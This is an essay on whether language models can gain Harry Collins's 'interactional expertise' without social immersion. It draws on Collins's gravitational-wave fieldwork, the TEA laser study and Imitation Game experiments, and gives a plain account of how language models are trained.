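# Can language models acquire interactional expertise without social immersion?

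## What is interactional expertise, and how is it usually acquired?

The sociologist Harry Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for an ability he noticed in himself. He could discuss gravitational-wave physics as the physicists do, though he could do none of their work. By 2016 he had spent more than forty years among the scientists searching for these waves, which are faint ripples in space-time. For about ten of those years, starting in the mid-1990s, he went to most of the field's conferences and emailed people in it continually. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, says that in all that time he built no apparatus, did no calculations and helped to write no papers.

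Crease (2007) reports in *Experts* that Collins noticed his own interactional expertise over lunch, when he found himself talking seamlessly with a table of gravitational-wave physicists. Collins had studied physics only to A-level (the exams English pupils sit at about eighteen). He told Crease that the physicists were never going to give him a job, but that a listener would have had trouble telling which person at the table was the outsider.

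An argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, better shows how far the talk could go. LIGO was a project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Collins took up the case of a disaffected LIGO scientist and argued that the team needed to do more basic research on noise, using a 40-metre prototype, before it could build the big machines with confidence. Barish's answer sounds decisive. He said the prototype was already about as quiet as LIGO had to be, and arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity.

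Collins then asked whether the prototype had been power-recycled, meaning run in the arrangement that the full-size detectors would need to get enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that a new arrangement could bring new noise, but he classed it as "technical" noise, which is hard to remove but does not threaten the design.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, print this exchange with a note in which Collins asks readers who have followed the physics so far to stop and try to work out what he said next. Most people can follow a clear explanation, but few could have come up with the question about power recycling. Interactional expertise is the ability to come up with such a question. The transcript illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, because Collins is the theorist, the example and the annotator. He did not think he had beaten Barish. The decision remained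 with the physicists, and Collins wrote that nothing depended on what he thought.

### Talking and doing

Interactional expertise is mastery of a specialist field's language, enough to discuss the field as its practitioners do, without the ability to practise it. Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans introduced the term in 2002. Collins (2004) developed the idea in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, placing it between knowledge that people can put into statements and bodily skill. Its counterpart, contributory expertise, is the ability to do a field's work and add to it, which is what most people mean when they call somebody an expert.

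Practitioners also need to speak their field's language. A gravitational-wave physicist masters one or two narrow specialties, such as the suspension of mirrors, and has to coordinate that work by talking with colleagues whose jobs he or she could not do. Collins and Evans therefore later broadened the term to cover everyone who speaks a field's language, including practitioners, and began to call people like Collins "special" interactional experts. The original, narrower sense is the useful one for thinking about language models.

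Collins sees the same ability in managers of large projects and in peer reviewers, who seldom practise the exact thing they are judging. *Spot the physicist*, a physicist's review in Physics World, favours giving a technical paper on gravitational waves to a physicist from another field over a sociologist who could pass for a specialist in conversation, because experience of doing physics would count for more than a qualitative grasp of what the specialists care about. This objection is about what the ability is good for, not whether it exists.

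Collins and Evans argue that a group can develop the language of a practice such as tennis only if its members play, but that one person can learn this language by talking with the players, without ever holding a racket. Collins's extreme case is someone blind and in a wheelchair from birth who learns about tennis through long and intensive conversation with tennis players. This person could not play, but could in principle understand the game as well as someone who had played all their life.

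Collins and Evans's strong interactional hypothesis is that, at its maximum, interactional expertise is indistinguishable from contributory expertise in any test that uses language alone. They offer it as a bold conjecture that may turn out wrong, and they have already qualified it for congenital conditions that affect early brain development.

The idea of interactional expertise grew partly out of a debate about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers could not be intelligent because they lacked bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described as almost totally disabled from birth yet completely fluent in speech. Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies, though he and Evans admit that Sacks was writing for another purpose and is an unreliable witness on this point.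 But Collins still held, years before there were chatbots worth testing, that computers could not be intelligent because nobody could socialise them.

### Years of conversation

People usually acquire interactional expertise through social immersion, or socialization, which means learning a group's language and judgements by taking part in its conversation over a long time. Collins and Evans have spoken conversation in mind, and by "language" they mean far more than vocabulary and grammar. They see speaking a field's language as itself a practice, involving many things that speakers know how to do but could not put into words. In their view, people pick it up much as they pick up a mother tongue.

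Perlman, in *The Value of Interactional Expertise*, summarises the stages Collins and Evans describe. The newcomer starts by interviewing the experts, moves on to discussion, and ends in conversation. By then, the experts talk willingly about their work and will even take criticism from the newcomer.

Interactional expertise takes years to acquire and comes in degrees. Collins and Evans suggest judging someone's claim to it partly by the length and depth of their immersion. They rank blind people highest, who have spent their whole lives immersed in the talk of sighted people. Collins, with ten intense years of immersion, ranks some way below them, and an ordinary fieldworker, with a year or two, ranks lower still. Collins and Evans do not accept classroom teaching as a substitute, because it makes students fluent in science as it is taught in classrooms, which differs from science at the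 research front.

Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy proposed a lower standard in 2014, under which it is enough to interact "interestingly" with the experts, wording they took from Collins and Evans's own 2002 paper. Collins and Evans rejected this as "interactional expertise lite". They argue that a person can hold strong and engaging views about a science without understanding it, and their usual example is the parents who campaigned against the MMR vaccine. The choice of standard matters for language models because almost any current chatbot can hold an interesting conversation with a specialist, so only the stricter standard leaves an open question.

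### The ladder of specialist knowledge

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans ranked the two kinds of expertise as the top two of five levels. The chess example below comes from a reader's notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009).

| Rung | What the person has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | A fact that would fit on a beer mat and does not equip anyone to act | Knowing how the bishop moves, without being a chess player |
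| Popular understanding | The gist of a field, from journalism and popular books | A keen reader of popular books about black holes |
| Primary source knowledge | What an outsider gets from a field's technical literature without contact with its members | A graduate in another subject who works through the physics journals in a library |
| Interactional expertise | Mastery of the field's language without its practice | Collins at lunch with the physicists |
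| Contributory expertise | The ability to do the field's work and add to it | A physicist who designs mirror suspensions for a detector |

Each level of expertise includes the ones below it, but the steps between levels are not equally large. Any educated member of society can move from the first level to the third by reading more, and harder, material. This requires only fluency in the language, some general schooling and an idea of how to use a library. Popular understanding serves well enough for settled science, while research journals introduce the reader to what the field is still arguing about.

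Collins and Evans argue that reading alone cannot take a person from the third rung to the fourth. Someone could read every paper on gravitational waves and remain an outsider, partly because specialists quietly ignore some published papers that look just like the rest. Such a reader lacks the specialists' tacit knowledge and can get it only by spending time with them.

The dispute about language models concerns this step from primary source knowledge to interactional expertise. A model has been trained on far more of the technical literature than any person could read, but it has never spent time among specialists. If Collins and Evans are right that the step requires social immersion, the model should remain on the third rung, with a great deal of primary source knowledge.

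### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. Collins came to the subject through a study, published in 1974, of how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. He later concluded that the term covered three different kinds of knowledge, which he calls relational, somatic and collective in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

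Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done it. Sometimes the knower is keeping it secret. More often the knower does not realise what the other person needs to be told, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". For example, a host who lends out a flat may forget to mention that the front door opens only if you lift the handle. Much of what the laser builders had to learn from one another was knowledge of this kind.

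Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Riders cannot explain how they do it, but Collins thinks scientists who study bodies and bicycles could in principle put this kind of tacit knowledge into words too.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and in Collins's account a person acquires it only by living in that group. Riding a bicycle through city traffic requires it, because the cyclist has to judge when a driver's hesitation means "go ahead", and what counts as pushy in one city may be ordinary manners in another. Collins holds that nobody can make this knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may explain the social tomorrow.

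A learner cannot easily tell the three kinds of tacit knowledge apart, because they usually come mixed together and, while they stay tacit, the learner has to get them all from somebody who has them. This makes it hard to say what immersion in a field supplies. If it mostly supplies knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been, a field that wrote enough down could in time do without immersion. If it mostly supplies collective knowledge, more writing would not help, at least on Collins's view. Somatic knowledge matters less here, because interactional expertise does not include the ability to do the work.

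### The Imitation Game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the Imitation Game, which they adapted from the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machines. A judge who belongs to a group puts the same questions to two hidden people, one a member of the group and the other an outsider pretending to be one. The judge compares the answers and says which person is the member.

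### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers set most of these weights in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large corpus of web pages, books, papers, computer code and other text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

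*Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes neural networks as making random guesses and having the better ones reinforced. This is roughly right, except that the program calculates each correction instead of relying on lucky guesses. Nobody enters facts about physics by hand. Any regularity that helps the model predict what physicists write can end up in the weights, and this may include habits of judgement that no physicist ever stated as a rule.

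A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and is not much use for answering questions. Post-training is the later stage that shapes it into something people can consult, and it draws on several sources:

- Human ratings. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers commonly train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the first until its answers score well.
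- Expert examples. Specialists write out good answers, and the model trains on them much as it did on the original corpus.
- Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the result (whether the sum is right, whether the code runs), and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. For these tasks no person has to judge each answer.

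Many systems also use retrieval when they answer. Software searches the web or a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the user's request, without changing the model's weights. Retrieval can supply a paper from last week or an obscure report, but this material is usually still text.

Only some of a model's training involves people responding to it, and very little of it resembles ten years of attending conferences. Collins says that humans give models a kind of retrospective socialisation, but he does not count it as real socialisation. Schneier and Palmer (2026), in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, object that training leaves out conversation between people, which makes up the vast majority of the language people produce. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply this point to science, contrasting how models gather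 data with how experts form judgements, mostly through speech within closed groups.

### The question

In 2004, Collins defined interactional expertise as something people learn "through linguistic socialisation among the practitioners". Read strictly, this definition rules out any model trained on text, without any test of what it can say about physics. It is more informative to separate the ability from the way people usually acquire it, and to ask whether socialisation is necessary.

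Language models now talk fluently about many specialist fields. They learned mainly from the written record, which is everything a field has put into text, including papers, textbooks, forum posts, reviews and transcripts. Either that record can give a model the expertise Collins gained from years in specialists' company, or the models' fluency falls short of that expertise somewhere, and a specialist could detect the gap by asking the right questions.

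## Why might reading a field's papers not be enough?

Collins and Evans built their case for immersion on fieldwork among scientists, much of which Collins did decades before anyone could put a question to a language model. The argument has four premises:

1. To discuss a field as its members do, a person needs tacit knowledge that the members rely on in their own discussions, such as a sense of which published work deserves attention.
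2. The field's publications leave out much of this knowledge.
3. People who only read the publications fail to acquire it, while people who join the members' conversation can succeed.
4. No other way of learning could supply it.

If all four premises are true, neither a person nor a machine can acquire interactional expertise without social immersion. Two of Collins's field studies, one of a paper that physicists ignored and one of a laser that would not work, bear on the first three. The fourth is much harder to support by observing people.

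### A paper that physicists ignored

Late in 2010, a physicist sent Collins a paper in which he argued that LIGO, a billion-dollar international effort to detect gravitational waves, could never work. LIGO's detectors are interferometers, which split a beam of light, send the two halves through a vacuum down long arms, and compare them when they return. The physicist, whom Collins calls John Clapham, argued that a gravitational wave would have a visible effect only if the light travelled through a dielectric, an insulating material such as glass.

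Clapham was a physics professor, and his paper looked like ordinary physics. A gravitational wave specialist told Collins that "this man knows how to write a scientific paper". In *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*, Collins (2014) used the case to compare the resources that experts and outsiders have for assessing a maverick claim.

*Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, an earlier working paper on the same study, describes how Collins emailed Clapham's paper to a dozen scientists in the field. He asked them to treat it as if a colleague had sent it in everyday email. He told them he wanted to know what they did with papers like this, not whether the argument was valid. Ten replied, five of them very senior. Two had heard of the journal, one had heard of Clapham and nobody had heard of the paper. None intended to study it further, and only two would ask anyone else's opinion.

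Several respondents thought Clapham had ignored long-standing experimental evidence for relativity, but only one, a senior theorist, said he could dismiss the paper on technical grounds, because it disagreed with calculations he had done some years earlier. Collins points out that those calculations assumed what Clapham was challenging. Four respondents complained that Clapham mostly cited himself and a few papers in obscure journals. Another theorist had ignored all papers of this type since the mid-1990s.

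Physicists have to make such choices quickly. One respondent kept a folder of about 800 papers that he had downloaded but not yet read, though he thought many of them were good. Another volunteered that he knew about "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein".

This is decent evidence for the first premise. Specialists share a sense of what to ignore, and anyone who took Clapham's paper seriously in conversation with them would sound like an outsider. But the study covers only one paper and ten replies from one field. Collins defends the small number by arguing that members of a close-knit community hold a common view, so a few can speak for the rest. He is assuming part of what he wanted to show, though the fact that all ten respondents refused is consistent with a common view.

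### Which of the physicists' reasons could a reader find?

Collins and Thorne list eight grounds for ignoring the paper. Collins drew the first from his own understanding of how scientific training works, and the respondents supplied the other seven. He doubts that outsiders could use most of them, but a thorough enough reader could work out a fair number of them.

| Ground for ignoring the paper | What a thorough reader could recover |
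|---|---|
| 1. Training directs attention towards some work and away from other work | Which journals and authors the specialists cite, though not what they think of the rest |
| 2. Tacit aspects of style | Perhaps a good deal, given enough examples of papers that specialists took up and papers they ignored |
| 3. Never heard of the journal | How rarely mainstream papers cite the journal |
| 4. Never heard of the author | How rarely mainstream papers cite the author |
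| 5. Never came across this article or similar ones by the author | Whether anyone took up the author's earlier articles |
| 6. The author has little record of accomplishment | The list of publications, but not the standard for judging it |
| 7. The journal and paper depend on a small circle of authors who cite one another | Nearly all of it, from the reference lists |
| 8. A typical cranky attack on relativity, a subject past its sell-by date | The evidence for relativity and the long history of attacks on it |

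Collins used himself as "litmus paper", reasoning that if he could not use a ground after decades among these physicists, people with less experience could not either. He ruled out the first six grounds and found only the last useful. He had never heard of the journal or the author, but he did not know which journals and authors a physicist should recognise, so he could not conclude anything from this. He thought outsiders might learn to spot the incestuous citations, but he could not see how to turn this into a rule, since one respondent had pointed out that Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did.

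But much of the evidence was public, and some of the respondents looked up Clapham or the journal online before answering. Clapham had posted more than 50 papers on arXiv, the server where physicists share papers before publication, and the latest 40 were all in "general physics", a category that physicists rate below the others. The respondents also drew on their sense of what is normal in their field. An experienced physicist from a different field searched for Clapham online too and saw "no obvious red flags", so general training in physics does not seem to provide that sense.

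Collins's own difficulty with the list is a problem for the argument. He is the standard example of an interactional expert, yet by his own account he could not use six of the eight grounds. He explains that he was immersed in gravitational-wave physics, not physics as a whole. Even so, he correctly guessed before sending out the paper that the specialists would ignore it. If an interactional expert can predict the specialists' verdict without most of their reasons, a reader who fails to recover all eight grounds may still have interactional expertise.

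### What software found in the text

*A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) reports a more direct test of what can be learned from a paper's text. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, ran papers through the software that screens submissions to it. The software first compares a paper's technical vocabulary with that of arXiv's existing research communities. It then ignores the technical content and measures how often the author uses the most common words, which also indicates membership of a scientific community. In the year to July 2015, arXiv rejected 537 physics submissions, and the software had flagged 88% of those it could process.

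The system would also have flagged Clapham's paper. According to *Automating the Horae* (2016), Ginsparg said in an interview that it immediately flags articles on topics that are long out of date. So software can get at least part of the eighth ground from text, without any socialization.

The software did much worse on papers by respectable scientists whom their colleagues had stopped believing. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who founded the search for gravitational waves, and a co-author published a paper reporting a link between his detector's signals and bursts of gamma rays. The result would have deserved a Nobel Prize if true. But most specialists had lost faith in Weber's detections around 1975, and when Collins asked around in the late 1990s, he found nobody who had read the paper. The software did not flag it as fringe, nor did it flag three other papers that Collins and colleagues chose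 because specialists gave them little credit. A specialist called one of these technically correct but groaned at seeing yet another paper on the subject.

The test used only four hand-picked papers, and the authors admit that the low standing of one of them depends on a single referee's opinion. They call the software a generous stand-in for an outsider. It is generous in drawing on more than half a million papers, but it only compares patterns of words. It cannot follow a reference to a later paper and see whether the later author believed the result. The test shows that a paper's vocabulary and style can look normal after the field has given up on its claims, but not that the rest of the literature contains no sign of this.

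Counting citations would not help much either. By August 2015, Google Scholar listed 2,142 citations of Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper on the MMR vaccine and autism. A reader would learn far more from what the citing papers said about it than from the count.

### The laser that would not work

The fringe-paper study tested no outsiders other than Collins himself, so it is weak evidence on whether people who only read will fail. Better evidence comes from his earlier study of laboratories building the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone,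 though several had tried. Every laboratory that learned to build a working laser had been in contact with a laboratory that already had one, through visits, phone calls or an exchange of staff.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains one way to fail at building the laser. The laser needs a very short pulse of electricity, because a longer one gives an arc time to form in the gas. A large capacitor stores the charge and releases it through a lead to the top electrode. A wire's inductance opposes rapid changes in current, and longer wires have more inductance. A circuit diagram shows what connects to what, but it does not normally show how long the wires should be. Builders working from the diagram naturally put the capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, on the bench. This made the lead too long, and the laser would not work.

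People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser copied the metal frame they had seen there, which held the capacitor upside down just above the electrode and so kept the lead short. Collins and Thorne point out that a builder could get this right by following local custom, without knowing anything about inductance. Specialists only later described the difference in terms of inductance.

The laser study is strong evidence that publications can leave out something essential without anyone intending it. But the study is about building things, and interactional expertise does not include that ability. Two of the scientists told Collins about failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser. These go-betweens sound rather like interactional experts, and talking to them was not enough. Scientists who visited successful laboratories often failed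 as well, because their hosts did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the exact curve its source had specified, while another got good results with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Scientists who built the laser deliberately left some information out of their articles. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British universities saw one another as competitors, and one scientist said he told visitors the truth but not the whole truth. A franker article could have supplied this information. Collins did not claim that building the laser from print was impossible. By 1974 one journal had published instructions with scale drawings and part numbers, and an American group was trying to build from them, though it began by phoning the authors to check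 the figures.

Collins (2001) described a similar case, a delay in repeating a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, which he blamed at least partly on missing tacit knowledge. Pinch (2013) has questioned some of Collins's examples of tacit knowledge and the conclusions he draws from them. The safest conclusion about the laser is that its builders lacked relational tacit knowledge, and anyone can now learn about the lead by reading.

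### Why new science travels by speech

Collins and Thorne think that a field's papers will always lag behind what its researchers know. As old know-how gets into print, researchers are already inventing and learning new techniques, which they talk about before they write about them. Most new ideas come to nothing, so there is little reason to write them all up. Collins and Thorne describe specialists arguing in small groups, mostly out loud, until they reach some agreement, and publishing formal papers later. They count email as part of this conversation if the correspondents already know each other in person.

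The groups are small and hard to enter for several reasons. Members have to agree on words for things nobody has described before, and Collins thinks they could not if outsiders kept reopening the basic assumptions. They divide up the practical work, so each has to trust what the others report. Among the laser builders, nearly every laboratory also preferred to share information with people who had something to offer in return.

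Speech matters most when scientists disagree about what a working experiment looks like. A TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so nobody had to argue about whether it worked. In the early 1970s, physicists had no such check on a gravitational-wave detector, because they were still arguing about whether a good detector should detect anything. Repeating Weber's experiment could not settle the matter because the two sides disagreed about what counted as a proper repeat. As Collins told Physics Today, the physicists had to reach broad agreement that Weber had mishandled his data and statistics. Both sides published their results, but Collins and colleagues say that papers only rarely hint at how much credit specialists give one another's claims.

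These points make the second premise most convincing for current scientific debates, such as last month's arguments about a noisy detector. As a field approaches consensus, Collins and Thorne expect the writing to reflect it, and they don't dispute that a reader can learn settled science from text. The premise is therefore weak for a dispute that ended thirty years ago, if historians or the participants have since written about it.

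### Growing up before specialising

Collins also thinks that specialist immersion works only because of the immersion that came before it. In his fractal model, a society consists of groups within groups. Gravitational-wave physicists, for example, are a group inside physics, which is inside science, which is inside the wider society. People learn the ways of each group by spending time in it, and an Imitation Game can test for membership at any level.

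Collins divides socialization into three stages. In primary socialization, a child learns to speak and acquires basic moral ideas within the family. In secondary socialization, the child learns written language and a first set of technical concepts at school. In tertiary socialization, a person learns a specialist language and skills through higher education or an apprenticeship. Collins thinks a language model starts well into the second stage, with writing, and never goes through the first.

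Collins compares the research group to a family. Both are small and trusting, and limit what a newcomer hears. Parents always call a rattle a rattle, and Collins speculates that this consistency first gives children the idea that some statements are true. The internet has no such limits, so it exposes a learner to all kinds of opinions at once.

To separate this problem from the question of whether machines are conscious, Collins imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read and has access to the internet but no family. The baby is fully conscious, but Collins thinks it would never form a stable picture of the world. This is the closest he comes to arguing that any learner, human or not, needs socialization. Nobody can run the experiment, so his conclusion is a guess. He also accepts that language models learn excellent English from the same disorderly text, so a learner can extract at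 least some stable order from it without a family.

The fractal model requires more immersion than it first appears to. Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a language model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did, but they say it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, as Collins himself did. If he acquired interactional expertise despite that gap, the gap alone cannot be a reason to deny the expertise to a model.

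### Three different claims about immersion

People who say that interactional expertise requires immersion could mean any of these:

- People can become fluent in a specialist field only through immersion.
- Any learner, human or not, can become fluent in a specialist field only through immersion.
- Fluency that a learner gained in some other way is not interactional expertise, however good it is.

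The field studies support the claim about people. Laser builders who relied on print failed, and an experienced physicist from another field who looked Clapham up online found no obvious reason for suspicion. Collins adds the case of Thabo Mbeki, the South African president, who in 1999 urged members of parliament to read the online literature on the dangers of the HIV drug AZT. Someone who read it could easily have concluded that scientists were still arguing about giving pregnant women a short course of AZT to protect their babies, but specialists hardly disagreed. Collins allows that Mbeki may have had political reasons for his position, so the case is not a clear example of a reader being misled. None of these cases tested whether a well-read outsider can hold a conversation with specialists, which would require a test designed for the purpose.

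Laboratory visits cannot support the claim that fluency learned from books should not be called interactional expertise. Anyone who makes this claim has to explain why the way a speaker learned should matter if they are as fluent as someone who learned through immersion.

The claim about all learners matters most for predicting what language models can do, and it depends on the fourth premise. Evidence about people cannot establish it, because people have limits that other learners may not share. The most obvious limit is how little they can read. arXiv received 55,667 physics submissions in the year to July 2015, or about 150 a day. A physicist with 800 unread papers in a folder relies on colleagues to tell him which ones are worth reading. Someone who had read everything might not need to ask. They would also know that mainstream physicists hardly ever cite Clapham's journal, so they could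 use "never heard of the journal" as evidence in a way that Collins could not.

Collins and Thorne accept that a language model might "stumble on" similar criteria from written sources alone, because the mainstream literature would rarely take fringe ideas seriously. But they object that physicists would be uncomfortable with statistics as a substitute for judgement, and that statistics would rule out every radical new idea. The physicists' discomfort is not evidence that the statistics would give wrong answers. The second objection is stronger, since a truly new idea has no record to go on. But the ten physicists also relied heavily on Clapham's record, and they knew they might miss an Einstein that way.

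Reading more helps only with what somebody has written down, so the laser is a stronger case for immersion than the fringe paper. Before anyone published anything about the length of the lead, reading every paper on TEA lasers would have taught a person no more about it than reading one. However, one of the laser's developers told Collins that the crucial skill lay in how the mechanical parts behaved electrically, and compared it to the "black art" of building radar transmitters. If radar engineers had written some of that art down, a reader who also knew their literature might have worked out where to put the capacitor.

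## What have tests on people shown about immersion?

The Imitation Game lets researchers compare people who have spent years among a group with people who have not. Collins and Evans run each game in two directions. In one, a colour-blind person pretends to have ordinary colour vision, and a judge with ordinary colour vision (a "colour perceiver") asks the questions. In the other, a colour perceiver pretends to be colour-blind, and the judge is colour-blind.

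Neither colour-blind people who pretend to see colours nor colour perceivers who pretend to be colour-blind have ever had the vision they claim, but they differ in how much they have heard about it. Colour-blind people hear colour perceivers discuss colours all their lives, while most colour perceivers have seldom heard a colour-blind person describe what the world looks like. If immersion is what matters, judges should do no better than chance at identifying the colour-blind pretenders, but should usually identify the colour-perceiving ones.

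In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and Hall reported that judges could not tell colour-blind people pretending to perceive colour from real colour perceivers. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers' explanation that the colour-blind players had been immersed in the language of colour perceivers all their lives. The team also ran the game with perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. People who lack perfect pitch have rarely spent much time talking with those who have it, and the judges could tell when they were pretending to have it.

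### Scoring the game

The Cardiff researchers turn the judges' verdicts into a number called the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right verdicts − wrong verdicts) ÷ all verdicts

Judges who cannot decide count towards the total but not as right or wrong. A ratio of 1 means that every judge found the pretender, and a ratio near 0 means that they did no better than guessing.

Suppose, with invented counts, that 20 colour perceivers each judge a game with a colour-blind pretender. Seven are right, six are wrong and seven cannot decide, so the ratio is (7 − 6) ÷ 20, or 0.05. In the reverse game, 15 of 20 colour-blind judges are right, one is wrong and four cannot decide, so the ratio is (15 − 1) ÷ 20, or 0.7. If 20 judges tossed coins, the ratio would average 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.22. A ratio of 0.05 is therefore what guessing would produce, while 0.7 is very unlikely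 to be luck.

A low ratio is harder to interpret than a high one, because it may result from good pretenders, poor judges or questions that are too easy. In the late 1980s, Collins ran games in which men pretended to be women. He hoped to show that women would detect the pretenders better than men would, but found no such difference. Collins and Evans later blamed this partly on a noisy design. In a better version of the game, male and female judges both identified the pretender more often than expected by chance.

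### A sociologist among the physicists

Collins then took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine more physicists in the field received both sets of answers and had to identify Collins's. According to *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), seven judges could not tell and two chose Collins as the real physicist. The identification ratio would be (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or about −0.22.

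Retellings have exaggerated the story. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) first described it as a social scientist fooling a panel of judges, but then explained that Collins did not regard it as bluffing. According to *faking versus making*, a more recent popular account, all but one of the judges took the sociologist for the physicist. Most of the judges actually said they didn't know.

If each judge had a one-in-five chance of spotting Collins, all nine would miss him about 13% of the time, because nine is a small number of judges. They also all read the same seven pairs of answers, so adding judges would not have shown how well he would answer other questions.

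The rules helped him too. Collins and Evans acknowledge that they banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate, and removed obvious signs of style. The ban on mathematics is reasonable if interactional expertise excludes the ability to calculate, but it ruled out the questions most likely to expose him. The judges also read a finished exchange, so they could not follow up on a vague answer as a physicist could in conversation.

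A second game, with questions written for 2015, was a better test because it included more kinds of people. By then Collins was going to only about one meeting a year and expected his expertise to have faded. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, set eight questions. One was how an interferometer's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if its laser were ten times as powerful. Another was what physicists should conclude if the detectors ran for five years, through a supernova in our galaxy, and detected nothing.

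Nine people answered, and Collins had the 72 answers shuffled so that markers judged each one separately. Markers gave an answer 4 points if its author seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, 3 if it showed understanding, 2 if it was unconvincing and 1 if its author did not seem to know the field. Each person could score at most 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 other gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
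|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The first column of marks matters most. Collins came within two points of the specialists, while scientists who worked down the corridor from the specialists did hardly better than the social scientists. These astronomers and astrophysicists averaged 2.4 per question, just above "unconvincing", compared with 3.1 for Collins and 3.4 for the specialists. They had physics degrees and practical research experience, and Collins had neither in physics. So general training in a neighbouring science did not make up for lacking the years Collins had spent talking with people in the field.

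The other columns show how much the marks depend on the judge. The two social scientists who did not know Collins's work gave everybody between 17 and 20. Collins later asked two physicists at another university, a theoretical optical physicist and a particle physicist, to mark the answers. One gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19, the only marker or group of markers to put a wide gap between them. This puzzled Collins, who wondered whether style was partly responsible. The other physicist's marks were close to random. Members of the specialty therefore have to judge whether a speaker has interactional expertise, because even professional scientists outside it may be unable to tell.

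### What Collins lost when he stayed away

Collins had given the specialists only 23 points, so he checked where he had marked them down. One question asked what noise a detector would escape by being underground. Collins had answered that building underground was mainly a way to avoid gravity gradients, small changes in the pull of gravity on the mirrors, which he attributed mostly to wind changing the density of the air. He thought the physicists had got it wrong. After many inquiries, he learned that his answer had been correct ten years earlier. Physicists had since found that the effect of the air was small and the serious problem came from tiny ripples in the ground.

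Collins calls this an iconic example of how interactional expertise degrades without constant contact. But he documents the change by quoting two published reviews, one from 2000 with the older view and one from 2011 with the newer one. Someone who had never met a physicist could have learned about the ripples from the 2011 review, so at least on this point, reading would have kept Collins up to date too.

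Collins felt a greater loss in no longer knowing many of the physicists. When detectors picked up the first gravitational wave in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from two days of the physicists' discussion. He knew only about 20 of the 45 people who wrote them. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. Without knowing the writers, he could not tell how seriously to take what they wrote. When he told one physicist that an argument seemed very weird, the physicist replied that it was less weird considering who had made it. Collins believed he could update his technical knowledge with a few emails or phone calls, but that getting to know the people again would take years.

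The second game's eight questions were all about physics and did not test this knowledge of people, so Collins could score 25 even though he no longer knew more than half of those emailers. A good score in his physics games therefore doesn't show that a player has much sense of whose claims to credit, and that sense is Collins's best case for immersion.

### Blind players and better controls

Collins and Evans's hardest test of learning by language alone used people who had been blind since early childhood. They did not really believe their strong hypothesis, that talk alone can make someone as fluent as a practitioner, and they looked for the point where it failed but did not find it. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) includes an exchange in which a sighted judge asked how accurately a person can see whether a tennis ball has touched the line. The blind participant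 replied that tennis players are seldom level with the line, and that even a line judge could not see a gap of one millimetre.

The answer is good, but a sensible person could work out some of it from geometry. The players had also had some sight as small children, so Collins and Evans told the judges to ask only about adult life. They describe the experiment as close to perfect.

In the reverse game, sighted people posing as blind did much worse. Arsal, a psychologist, and her colleagues identified several design features that made the comparison hard for psychologists to interpret. Judges wrote their own questions, and some presumably asked harder ones than others. Some participants played more than one role and could carry what they had learned from one game into the next, yet the analysis treated their results as independent.

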